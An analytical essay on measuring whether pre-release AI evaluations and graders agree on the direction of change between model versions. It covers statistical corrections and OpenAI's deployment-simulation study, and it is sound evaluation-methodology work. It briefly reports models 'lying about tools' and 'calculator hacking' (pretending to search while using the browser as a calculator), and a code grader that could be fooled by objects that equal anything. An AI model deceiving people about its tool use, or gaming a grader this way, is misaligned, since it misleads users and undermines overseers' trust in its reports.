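Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, simulated unrelated series. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in 5% of the simulations, but when each value had a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, their 1992 test did so in around 20% to 30%. A bigger sample does not help, since the error rate of a closely related test grew with the number of observations.

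They proposed corrections, which amount to removing what each series' own past explains before comparing the two, and tried them on professional forecasts of US growth from 1992 to 2005. The 1992 test found strong evidence that forecasters could tell whether growth in the current year would be above or below 3%. With the corrections, the evidence was no longer significant. (It survived when they sorted growth into four ranges instead of two.)

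Pagan instead uses the correlation between the two series of phases, which removes the shared trend just as kappa does (the two are equal if both series rise equally often), and calculates its standard error in a way that allows for runs. Between 1875 and 1997, the Australian and American stock markets were in the same phase in 61% of months, and the correlation between their phases was 0.16. This correlation was 10.2 standard errors from zero with the ordinary standard error, but only 2.0 with the corrected one. *Synchronization of cycles (2006)* formally sets out tests of this kind, both for series that are unrelated and for series that move together perfectly. In *Concordance in business cycles*, McDermott and Scott used their own significance test and found only limited evidence that the major industrial economies generally share their cycles.

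These corrections need long series. Pagan had more than 1,400 months of stock prices, but few AI models have had even 20 public releases. In the simulations with only 20 observations, some of the corrected tests still gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

### Subtracting the average gain

An analyst can remove the trend before computing the agreement rate, rather than correcting the rate afterwards. To do this, the analyst subtracts each method's average change from each of its changes and then takes the signs. The two methods then agree on an update if both changes were above their method's average or both were below it.

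In the earlier example, the average change over eight updates was 1.4 points for the panel and 1.9 for the grader. Subtracting each method's average from its changes turns update 7 from an agreement into a disagreement, because the panel's rise of 0.5 points was below its average while the grader's rise of 5 points was above its own. With the same 2-point square band, agreement falls from 4 of 6 updates to 3 of 6.

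Unlike kappa, this method still works when neither score ever falls. But it counts a version that gains 1 point as a fall if the average gain is 3, although no user is worse off. To find out whether a test would catch a version that is actually worse than its predecessor, the analyst needs data that include real falls.

Subtracting the average gain also assumes that the trend is steady. Suppose two unrelated benchmarks each gain about 10 points on each of the first five updates and then, as the scores approach the maximum, about 2 points on each of the next five. The average gain is about 6 points. Subtracting it leaves both benchmarks up on the first five updates and down on the last five, so they agree every time.

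Harding and Pagan show that subtracting a curve instead of a constant, the obvious remedy, can badly distort the results. Economists often use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to a series and keeps the deviations from it. In US output, the filter produces an apparent recession from late 1994 to early 1996, in the middle of one of the longest peacetime expansions on record. It also shortens the average cycle from 72–96 months to about 30. An analyst who subtracts a constant trend can always add the average back to recover the original rises and falls, but there is no simple way to recover them after subtracting a flexible curve. Eight or ten updates are also too few to fit such a curve.

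### From correlation to agreement on sign

If the changes are centred on zero, whether naturally or after subtraction, and follow a normal distribution, there is an exact link between their correlation r and the share with the same sign:

directional agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

*High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data (2014)* traces the formula to Sheppard in 1899, and *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation (2023)* applies it to the signs of share price changes to estimate how closely the prices move together.

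The formula above has a geometric explanation. Any two normal variables with correlation r can be built from a random point on a plane, with every direction from the centre equally likely. Each variable's sign depends on which side of its own line through the centre the point lies. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r), which is 90 degrees when r is zero and shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. The signs differ only if the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges with this angle, which has probability arccos(r)/π, so they agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

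| Correlation between changes | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.97 | 92% |

Without a noise band, 92% agreement requires a correlation of about 0.97 between the two methods' changes. If both methods measure the same true change and differ only through independent noise of equal size, the standard deviation of the true changes must be about 5.5 times that of the noise. A noise band makes 92% easier to reach because it removes the changes nearest zero, where most disagreements occur.

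The formula can be badly wrong when the changes are not normally distributed. In the earlier example with six versions, methods A and C moved in opposite directions three times, by 1 point each, and in the same direction twice, by about 20 points. The correlation between their changes is 0.99, which would imply 95% agreement if the changes were normally distributed and centred on zero, but the methods agree on only two of the five changes.

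### Changes that share a version or a release

Successive changes are correlated even if the versions' scores are independent. The first change is version 2's score minus version 1's, and the next is version 3's minus version 2's, so any error in version 2's score raises one change and lowers the other. If the errors are independent and have variance s², each change has noise variance 2s² and neighbouring changes have covariance −s², which gives a correlation of −1/2.

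Because successive changes share a version, agreements tend to follow agreements, and disagreements tend to follow disagreements. If version 2 scores too high on both methods, both rise and then both fall, so one coincidence produces two agreements. If it scores too high on one and too low on the other, the result is two disagreements. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* gives a formula for the covariance between the agreements of two related pairs of changes. For methods that record only unrelated noise, the formula implies a correlation of 1/9 between neighbouring agreements. Twenty successive changes then carry about as much information as 16 or 17 independent ones.

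The loss can be much greater when an analyst counts many categories of one release. Suppose a developer tracks 20 kinds of harmful behaviour over five updates and counts 100 changes. If one update makes the model refuse more requests, most of the 20 rates may drop together in both testing and real use, and the developer records about 20 agreements from a single event. Hiraishi and colleagues tried to solve this problem for repeated readings from one patient.

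A standard formula from survey sampling gives the size of the loss. If each release contributes m changes, and whether the methods agree on one has a correlation of c with whether they agree on another from the same release, N changes are worth about

N / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. With 20 categories and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 changes are worth about 15.

### Comparing all pairs of versions

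An analyst with few releases may be tempted to compare every version with every other. Ten versions give only nine successive changes but 45 pairs. The agreement over all pairs is closely related to Kendall's tau, a common measure of how similar two rankings are. Tau is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties these shares add up to one, so

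tau = 2 × agreement − 1.

Methods A and C agree on only 2 of the 5 successive changes, but on 12 of the 15 pairs of versions (80%), which gives a tau of 0.6. All three disagreements are between neighbouring versions, so the methods agree on all ten pairs that are further apart.

Distant pairs are easy to order because the real difference between the versions is larger, while the noise in each score stays the same. A guide from the R statistical software project makes a similar point about doctors who predict which of two patients will live longer. Guessing gives 50%, and a score of up to 55% is not very impressive because the order of some pairs is obvious.

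The shared trend also grows with distance. Take two unrelated benchmarks whose gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 3. Between versions four releases apart, the average gain is four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles, since independent gains partly cancel:

| Releases apart | Average gain | Standard deviation | Each benchmark rises | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
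| 1 | 2 | 3 | 75% | 62% |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 91% | 83% |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 98% | 96% |

A high tau across several years of models may therefore show only that scores on both benchmarks rise over time. For a developer choosing between the current version and the next, successive changes are the relevant comparison.

Ten versions give 45 pairs, but these are not independent because each version appears in nine of them. If there were no trend and the methods were unrelated, agreement over all 45 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The standard deviation for 45 independent comparisons would be about 7 points, so the agreement rate from these pairs is only about as precise as one from 16 independent comparisons.

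When there are ties, agreement no longer depends on tau alone. If a share v of pairs are tied on at least one method and count as failures, agreement is (1 − v + tau)/2. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations (2025)* shows how to calculate v. The chance that two versions tie on one method is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible scores. Suppose a safety test finds no harmful answers in 50% of versions, one in 30% and two in 20%. Two versions then tie with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%. If a second, unrelated test has the same score probabilities, 62% of pairs are tied on at least one test. Chance agreement is then only 19%, so an observed agreement of 40% may look very low but would be well above chance.

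### How many changes are enough

If two methods truly agreed on 90% of changes, they would still agree on 28 in a row about 5.2% of the time and on 29 in a row 4.7% of the time. An analyst therefore needs 29 agreements without a miss before the one-sided 95% lower bound on agreement passes 90%. Each miss raises the number considerably:

| Disagreements | Changes needed for a lower bound above 90% |
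|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

A company that releases four versions a year would need more than seven years to collect 29 updates, and its testing methods would be very unlikely to stay the same for that long. These figures also assume that the changes are independent. Even a lower bound above 90% must still be compared with chance agreement. If scores from both methods rose on all 29 updates, the bound would pass 90%, but the data would contain no information about whether the scores fall together.

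When each update supplies many changes, an analyst can allow for their dependence by resampling whole updates. The ordinary bootstrap draws changes individually, so it treats 20 categories from one update as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Resampling by update keeps all the categories from an update together. Each sample draws as many updates as the original data contained, with replacement, and the middle 95% of the agreement rates across samples form the interval. Recalculating the excess over chance in each sample gives an interval for that too.

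Suppose two methods track ten categories over four updates and agree on the direction of change in 10, 10, 9 and 5 of them. Overall agreement is 34 of 40, or 85%. Resampling the 40 changes individually gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Resampling whole updates gives about 10, because a sample may include the update with only 5 agreements twice or not at all.

Even 10 is probably too low, since four updates give a poor estimate of how much updates vary. Resampling by release also does not account for the errors that neighbouring updates share because they have a version in common. With a long series, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive updates to keep neighbours together, but four updates are too few to divide into blocks. If the methods agreed on every category of every update, every sample would show 100% agreement and the interval would have zero width. It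 is then safer to treat each update as a single observation, in which case agreement on all four gives a lower bound of only 47%.

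## How well do pre-release tests predict the direction of change in real use?

OpenAI has compared two kinds of pre-release safety test with how its models behaved after release. Williams and colleagues found that replaying old conversations with a new model correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in harmful behaviour (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was right for 7 (54%). Under other reasonable ways of counting the same data, the replay test's accuracy ranges from 71% to 100%, and under some of them it is only slightly more accurate than the usual test.

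### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model and delete everything after it. The unreleased model writes the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, decides whether the reply belongs to a category of misbehaviour, such as hate or lying about tools. Because the messages are a random sample of ordinary use, the share of replies in a category is a forecast of its rate in real use. If 50 of 200,000 replies contain hate, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

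After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies. Real use is the reference method, and the simulation is the test method. The researchers predict the direction of change by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. Judging by the published figures, both models appear to reply to the same conversations.

The study covers three updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" form that reasons before it answers. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, and most of the other nine are kinds of deception. They excluded conversations that had attached files or came from business customers, OpenAI employees or users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

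The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in early March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. They made the April forecasts before first looking at the real results on 21 April, but after the release, so the forecasts could not inform it. The researchers also registered three hypotheses in advance, but none was about the direction of change.

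### The usual test

Challenging Prompts is the test that OpenAI has used for release decisions and for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It consists of real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. The scores are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), 21% of GPT-5.4's answers to the harassment prompts were unsafe, while Williams and colleagues found harassment in about 0.06% of its replies in real use. The test could still show whether harassment is increasing or decreasing.

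Both kinds of test are still used. In September 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-6 Astra's results on difficult production prompts, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulated deployment of the model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 changes over three updates. Williams and colleagues focus on those where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI explains that these are the most important ones to get right before a release. There are 13:

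| Update | Category | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → 5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 (right) | 0.0 → 0.0 (tie) |
| | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 3.0 → 4.6 (right) | 0.9 → 8.7 (right) |
| | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 (right) | 11.7 → 15.9 (right) |
| | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 27.5 → 38.6 (right) | 24.1 → 29.4 (right) |
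| | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 (right) | 1.8 → 4.1 (wrong) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 (right) | 0.0 → 0.0 (tie) |
| | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 (right) | 15.9 → 2.1 (right) |
| | Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | 30.4 → 22.3 (right) | 16.3 → 7.7 (right) |
| | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 (wrong) | 6.6 → 3.9 (wrong) |
| GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 (right) | 0.0 → 0.0 (tie) |
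| | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 (right) | 2.1 → 5.7 (right) |
| | Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 (right) | 0.9 → 3.4 (right) |
| | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 (right) | 2.1 → 2.9 (wrong) |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation was correct for 84% of changes of this size.

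### Other ways to count

Williams and colleagues also publish the rates behind the 14 smaller changes, so it is possible to try other rules. The rows marked "calculated here" use those rounded rates:

| Changes counted | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) | Williams and colleagues |
| All except ties | 17 of 24 (71%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | calculated here |
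| Real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | Williams and colleagues |
| The same, except ties | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | calculated here |
| Real rate changed at least 2-fold | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | calculated here |
| The same, except ties | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | calculated here |
| Real change larger than sampling error | 10 of 13 (77%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | calculated here |
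| Test's own score changed at least 1.5-fold | 10 of 12 (83%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | calculated here |

The simulation is ahead in every row but one, where the two are level. Its lead ranges from nothing to 38 percentage points.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts are ties, all of them for extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the score stayed at its minimum. Williams and colleagues count a tie as a miss, which is defensible because a developer who saw no change would have had no warning that extremism would become more common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

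The simulation's extremism forecasts are only slightly more informative. OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each replay had about 200,000 replies, each forecast change for extremism amounts to about one incident. The simulation predicted the right direction all three times, but with differences this small, that could easily be luck.

On all 24 changes without a tie, the simulation was right only once more than Challenging Prompts.

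### Categories that move together

Always guessing "up" would have been right for 8 of the 13 large changes. Guessing the direction in which most categories moved in each release would have been right for 10, but a forecaster would have needed to know that direction in advance. Most of the large changes were rises in GPT-5.1, falls in GPT-5.2 and rises in GPT-5.4.

Challenging Prompts follows this pattern almost exactly. Its scores rose in all eight untied categories for GPT-5.1 and fell in all eight for GPT-5.2. Among the 10 large, untied changes, it predicted the direction correctly for the seven that followed the majority and incorrectly for the three that went against it. It may therefore measure a general trait of a model, such as how readily the model refuses requests, and be of little use for predicting which categories will get better or worse.

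The simulation correctly predicted two of the three exceptions, both falls in violent wrongdoing, but missed the third, a rise in sexual content in GPT-5.2. For that update, it predicted a fall in every category, as Challenging Prompts did, so neither method distinguished sexual content from the categories that fell.

### Real change or predicted change

The 1.5-fold band applies to the reference method's results, the real rates, which nobody knows before a release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure in its key points without mentioning that it applies only to large real changes.

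A developer who has only the forecasts must apply the cutoff to the forecast change instead. The simulation showed a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them. The count depends on rounding because some forecasts are very close to the cutoff. The forecast for sexual content in GPT-5.2 fell by a factor of 1.49, and including it would make the result 10 of 13.

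Under the same rule, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 13 of 17 cases, which narrows the gap from 38 points to 7. But a 1.5-fold change does not mean the same thing on both tests. The prompts were chosen because they provoke bad answers, and scores on them can swing widely when ordinary behaviour hardly changes.

Sorting the simulation's 27 forecasts by size as well as direction shows what it detected. "Flat" means a change of less than 1.5-fold in either direction:

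| | Forecast up | Forecast flat | Forecast down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real rate up** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Real rate flat** | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| **Real rate down** | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The two corner cells for opposite directions are empty, so the simulation never forecast a large fall when real use showed a large rise, or the reverse. But it identified only 7 of the 13 large real changes as large. It forecast little or no change for three of the eight large rises, which matter most for safety. One was harassment in GPT-5.1, which more than doubled in real use but rose only 1.4-fold in the simulation. A developer who investigated only when the simulation forecast a rise of at least 1.5-fold would have missed it.

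Five forecasts of large changes were followed by small changes in real use. The simulation showed violent wrongdoing falling by more than half in GPT-5.2, but the rate measured in real use rose by a quarter.

### Sampling error in the real rates

A 1.5-fold change can be well outside the noise for a common behaviour and well inside it for a rare one. Williams and colleagues report samples of about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. With these sizes and the usual standard error for independent samples, two cases show how the 1.5-fold band can go wrong:

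| | Rate per 100,000 | Size of change | Approximate incidents | Change divided by standard error | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 88.7 → 110.2 | 1.2-fold | 177 → 771 | 2.8 | no |
| Extremism, GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 2.5-fold | 4 → 2 | 1.0 | yes |

The band excludes the rise in sexual content, even though that rise is very unlikely to be sampling error, and includes the fall in extremism, which is based on about six incidents in total. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for extremism but not for sexual content.

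A band of 1.96 standard errors also leaves 13 changes, but two changes in sexual content replace two of the extremism changes. The simulation then gets the direction right for 10 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts for 8.

The sample sizes are uncertain. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports production rates based on at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model. GPT-5's sample must be larger than 200,000, because a single incident in a sample of that size would be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, and GPT-5's extremism rate is 0.1. If all four samples had 700,000 replies, 18 changes would exceed the sampling error, and the simulation would score 14 (78%) and Challenging Prompts 10 (56%). The simulation's share would hardly change, but its lead would be larger.

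### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

All three of the simulation's misses with the sampling-error band are for sexual content. It was wrong about the direction of this category in every update. Harassment makes a useful comparison, because there the forecasts were much too low but the direction was right twice:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harassment**, forecast per 100,000 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
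| Real rate | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Forecast as a share of the real rate | 55% | 52% | 58% |
| **Sexual content**, forecast per 100,000 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 92.1 |
| Real rate | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Forecast as a share of the real rate | 123% | 43% | 84% |

The simulated rate of harassment was consistently little more than half the real rate, so most of the error cancelled when model versions were compared. For sexual content, the error kept changing between versions. The forecasts were closer to the real rate on average, but that did not help predict the direction of change.

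One reason may be that people's conversations changed. GPT-5.2 produced sexual content in 37.8 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.1's conversations, but apparently in 100.3 when it continued its own. If so, changing only the conversations raised the rate by a factor of 2.7. GPT-5.2's users may have made different requests, or the model's own earlier replies may have changed the course of the conversations. Replaying old conversations can't capture either effect.

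For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues separated the two sources of error by replaying the model's own conversations after release and comparing the results with its real replies to the same kind of traffic. Any gap had to come from the simulation, such as a different system generating the replies or tools like web search behaving differently. Simulation errors caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since fixed the difference in how they generate replies, so newer simulations may do better.

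### Changes within one release

The real rates also vary while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within a release, leaving out weeks with unusually little data. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The change of model made more difference only among the categories that varied most.

Some of the weekly variation must be sampling error, because a week has far fewer conversations than a whole release. OpenAI also adjusts the instructions it gives to models already in use, which can change their behaviour without a new version. GPT-5.4 is missing from this comparison because the researchers had only two weeks of data for it.

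Even so, the finding makes it harder to treat each real rate as a fixed property of a version. GPT-5's rate is an average over about 14 weeks from August to November, and GPT-5.4's is over two weeks in March. If sexual content happened to be unusually common in those two weeks, the measured rise would partly reflect the date. A noise band that allowed for this would be wider than one for sampling error alone, and fewer than 13 changes might fall outside it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which could bring the dates of the forecast and the outcome closer together.

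### How strong is the evidence for a difference?

If the 13 large changes were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 64% to nearly 100% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. The intervals overlap, but a paired comparison is more informative because both tests were applied to the same 13 changes.

The two tests gave different results for five changes, and the simulation was right each time. If the tests were equally good, the chance of all five favouring the same test would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. This is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. Leaving out ties reduces the five to two, and the chance rises to 50%. Across all 27 changes, only the simulation was right in six cases, and only Challenging Prompts was right in two. If the tests were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time.

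These calculations overstate the evidence, because the changes are not independent. Three of the five cases come from the extremism category and the other two from violent wrongdoing. It might be more realistic to treat each release as one observation. The simulation did better in all three releases, but if the two tests were equally good, one or the other would still do so 25% of the time.

### Earlier forecasts and later scores

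The GPT-5.4 results depend on when OpenAI produced the figures. The system card from March contains the simulation's forecasts as they stood at the release. For the four categories that later changed by at least 1.5-fold, they look quite different from the April ones:

| GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | March forecast, per 100,000 | April forecast, per 100,000 | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 | up |
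| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 25.1 | up |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 7.9 | up |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | down |

The March forecasts got the direction right for one of the four, and the April forecasts for all four. Using the March figures would lower the simulation's total from 12 of 13 to 9 of 13. Part of the difference may be that the card seems to compare a replay of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2's real replies, so the simulation's constant errors would not cancel out. But OpenAI had the March figures when it released the model, and concluded from them that very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. In the final measurements, hate roughly doubled and extremism rose more than fivefold, although both remained rare.

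Challenging Prompts has a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives new scores for the older models. For the hate prompts, GPT-5.2's share of unsafe answers is now 7.3% instead of 2.1%, while GPT-5.4's is still 5.7%, so the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 becomes a fall instead of a rise. The same happens with sexual content involving minors. In both cases, the old scores matched the direction of change in real use and the new ones don't, so Challenging Prompts now gets 5 of 13 directions right instead of 7.

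With the new scores, the simulation would be right in all seven cases where the two tests differ, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The size of its lead over Challenging Prompts therefore depends on which of OpenAI's published figures one uses. OpenAI notes that it scores the latest versions of its older models and that results vary somewhat between runs. It does not publish the number of prompts in each category, so outsiders can't calculate a noise band for the scores.

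### The forecast that nothing will change

A developer could also skip testing and assume that each behaviour will stay as common as it was. This forecast predicts no change, so it can't be scored on direction, but Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of incidents they later observed.

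The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers had registered a hypothesis that it would beat the "no change" forecast, and the data did not support this (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had looked more favourable because of a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they found and corrected after seeing the results.

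The "no change" forecast is hard to improve on because many rates changed little. The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in only three of the nine categories where the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the 11 where it changed more.

The simulation's forecast was also on the correct side of GPT-5.2's real rate for these eight. So a developer who compared the forecast with the old model's known rate, instead of with a replay of the old model, would have predicted the right direction for 8 of 11 large changes (73%, calculated here).

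The accuracy of the forecasts varies a lot by category. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198.2. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system.

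### A grader on both sides

The simulation and the measurement of real use share a grader, so their agreement does not show whether the grader is right. A grading error has already produced a misleading result on Challenging Prompts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the share of unsafe answers to the hate prompts rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. If a grader made the same mistake with replayed and real conversations, both methods would wrongly show a rise in hate when a model became more willing to translate.

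## Do two graders scoring the same answers report the same progress?

When two graders score the same saved answers, any difference between their results comes from the graders, because the versions, questions and answers are identical. If one grader reports a large gain, the other usually does too, but they often disagree about small gains. Both graders can also report a change that never happened.

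### Five graders on mathematics

Fetanat's *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* tests this directly. Fetanat used a method called GRPO to train seven versions of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and the training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The original model and the seven trained versions then each wrote 32 answers to each of 1,819 test problems. A model gets credit for a problem if the grader accepts at least one of its 32 answers.

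Five graders marked the same answers. Three are programs that compare the final result with the correct one. The other two are language models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the smaller is the same model Fetanat trained.

| Grader | Original model's score | Gains of the seven trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Program: identical text | 61.5% | 29.0 to 33.0 points |
| Program: small numerical difference allowed | 62.0% | 29.0 to 32.8 points |
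| Program: algebraic equality | 61.6% | 28.4 to 32.3 points |
| Larger language model | 64.7% | 29.2 to 33.2 points |
| Smaller language model | 64.6% | 29.4 to 33.2 points |

The language models scored the original model about 3 points higher than the programs did. They also scored the trained versions higher by about the same amount, so most of the difference cancels out when calculating gains. For any one trained version, the highest and lowest of the five gains differ by at most 1.1 points.

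All 35 gains are positive, so directional agreement is 100%, but this is weak evidence because no score ever falls. The close match in the size of the gains and in the order of the versions is better evidence. The program that allows small numerical differences and the larger language model are one of the two least similar pairs of graders, yet they put 24 of the 28 pairs of versions in the same order. They disagreed on the order of three pairs, in which the versions were at most five problems apart, and the larger language model scored the remaining pair as a tie.

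*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found a similar result when five other graders re-marked the answers its main grader had scored. Stricter graders passed fewer answers, but correcting for each grader's offset largely restored the pass rates, and the order of the systems was stable under every grader.

### Headroom on code

Fetanat also trained the model on programming and tested it on 421 problems. For reasons explained below, only the two language-model graders and three trained versions remain in the results. The table converts the published percentages into problems solved:

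| Version | Larger grader | Smaller grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 404 | 402 |
| Trained against the larger grader, run 1 | 407 (+3) | 404 (+2) |
| Trained against the larger grader, run 2 | 407 (+3) | 408 (+6) |
| Trained against the smaller grader | 405 (+1) | 405 (+3) |

Both graders show a gain for all three trained versions, so directional agreement with no noise band is again perfect. But the graders differ on which version is best. The two runs against the larger grader differ only in random seed, and the larger grader scores them as equal while the smaller one puts run 2 four problems ahead. The larger grader also scores run 1 higher than the version in the last row, while the smaller grader reverses that order.

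All six gains fall within the estimated noise band, which leaves no changes on which to compare the graders. At a score of 96% on 421 problems, the standard error of a paired change is about 1 percentage point, or 4 problems, so a band of 1.96 standard errors excludes changes of fewer than about 8 problems. The band's exact width is unknown because Fetanat did not keep the graders' verdicts on individual problems. Fetanat does not claim that training improved the model's programming.

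The underlying problem is a lack of headroom, the distance between a version's score and the highest score the method can give. On mathematics, the five graders started with 35 to 39 points of headroom. On code, a version could solve only 17 more problems under the larger grader and 19 under the smaller one, and it would have had to solve nearly half of them to get outside the noise band. Headroom limits only how far a score can rise. A much worse version could still have lost hundreds of problems, so a benchmark with almost no headroom can still detect a serious decline.

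Successful training leaves less room for scores to rise. The three best mathematics versions now score between 94% and 98%, depending on the grader, so further progress on those problems would be as hard to detect as progress on code.

Allowing fewer attempts restores some room for scores to improve. With one attempt per problem instead of 32, the original model's score on code drops to 84% with the larger grader and 81% with the smaller. The gains are 1.3 to 1.5 points with the larger grader and 0.8 to 1.1 points with the smaller. But the order of the versions is still unstable. Under the larger grader, run 1 scores higher than run 2 with one attempt but lower with eight.

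A stricter grader can also have more headroom, but that headroom isn't always useful. In a separate experiment with two models that had not had this extra training, running the code against tests gave scores of about 43%, while grading by the larger language model gave 96% or 97%. Most of the gap came from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, because the prompts did not give the function name and the tests required a specific one. Adding the name raised one model's MBPP score from 12.5% to 79.4%. Most of the apparent headroom had therefore come from the missing names, and better programming could not have filled it. On HumanEval, whose prompts include the name, the language model's scores were only 5 to 9 points higher than the tests'.

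Saturation can also make graders seem to agree more than they do. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of how training affects models' character traits, had five grader set-ups re-mark 3,200 responses. It measured agreement only on models in the middle of the scale, because including models at the top or bottom inflates agreement.

### A grader that never ran the tests

Fetanat had planned to use all five graders on code as well. The three program graders, however, all ran the same testing program there, and an audit found four faults in it:

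- It defined HumanEval's test function but never called it.
- It stored the tests for another benchmark, APPS, without running them.
- It counted code that passed more than half of its tests as fully correct.
- It could be fooled by code that returned an object designed to equal anything.

The only error each fault could cause was passing bad code. The three graders would have agreed, but all their scores would have been too high.

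Fetanat fixed the faults but still withholds the trained versions' test results. The saved results were produced before a later revision that changed how the program treats problems whose tests it cannot safely extract. Fetanat also dropped the three versions trained with the faulty program as their grader.

The study also withdraws an earlier argument that the small gains on code were real. It relied on two training runs having changed the verdicts on some of the same problems in the same direction. But each problem is either solved or unsolved, so if two runs both differ from the original model on a problem, they must differ in the same direction. This agreement is therefore always 100%.

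### When the grader changes between versions

If a new grader scores the new version, the measured change also includes the difference between the two graders.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured that difference on 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. Old and new versions of the same graders marked identical essays:

| Grader update | Shift in average mark |
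|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
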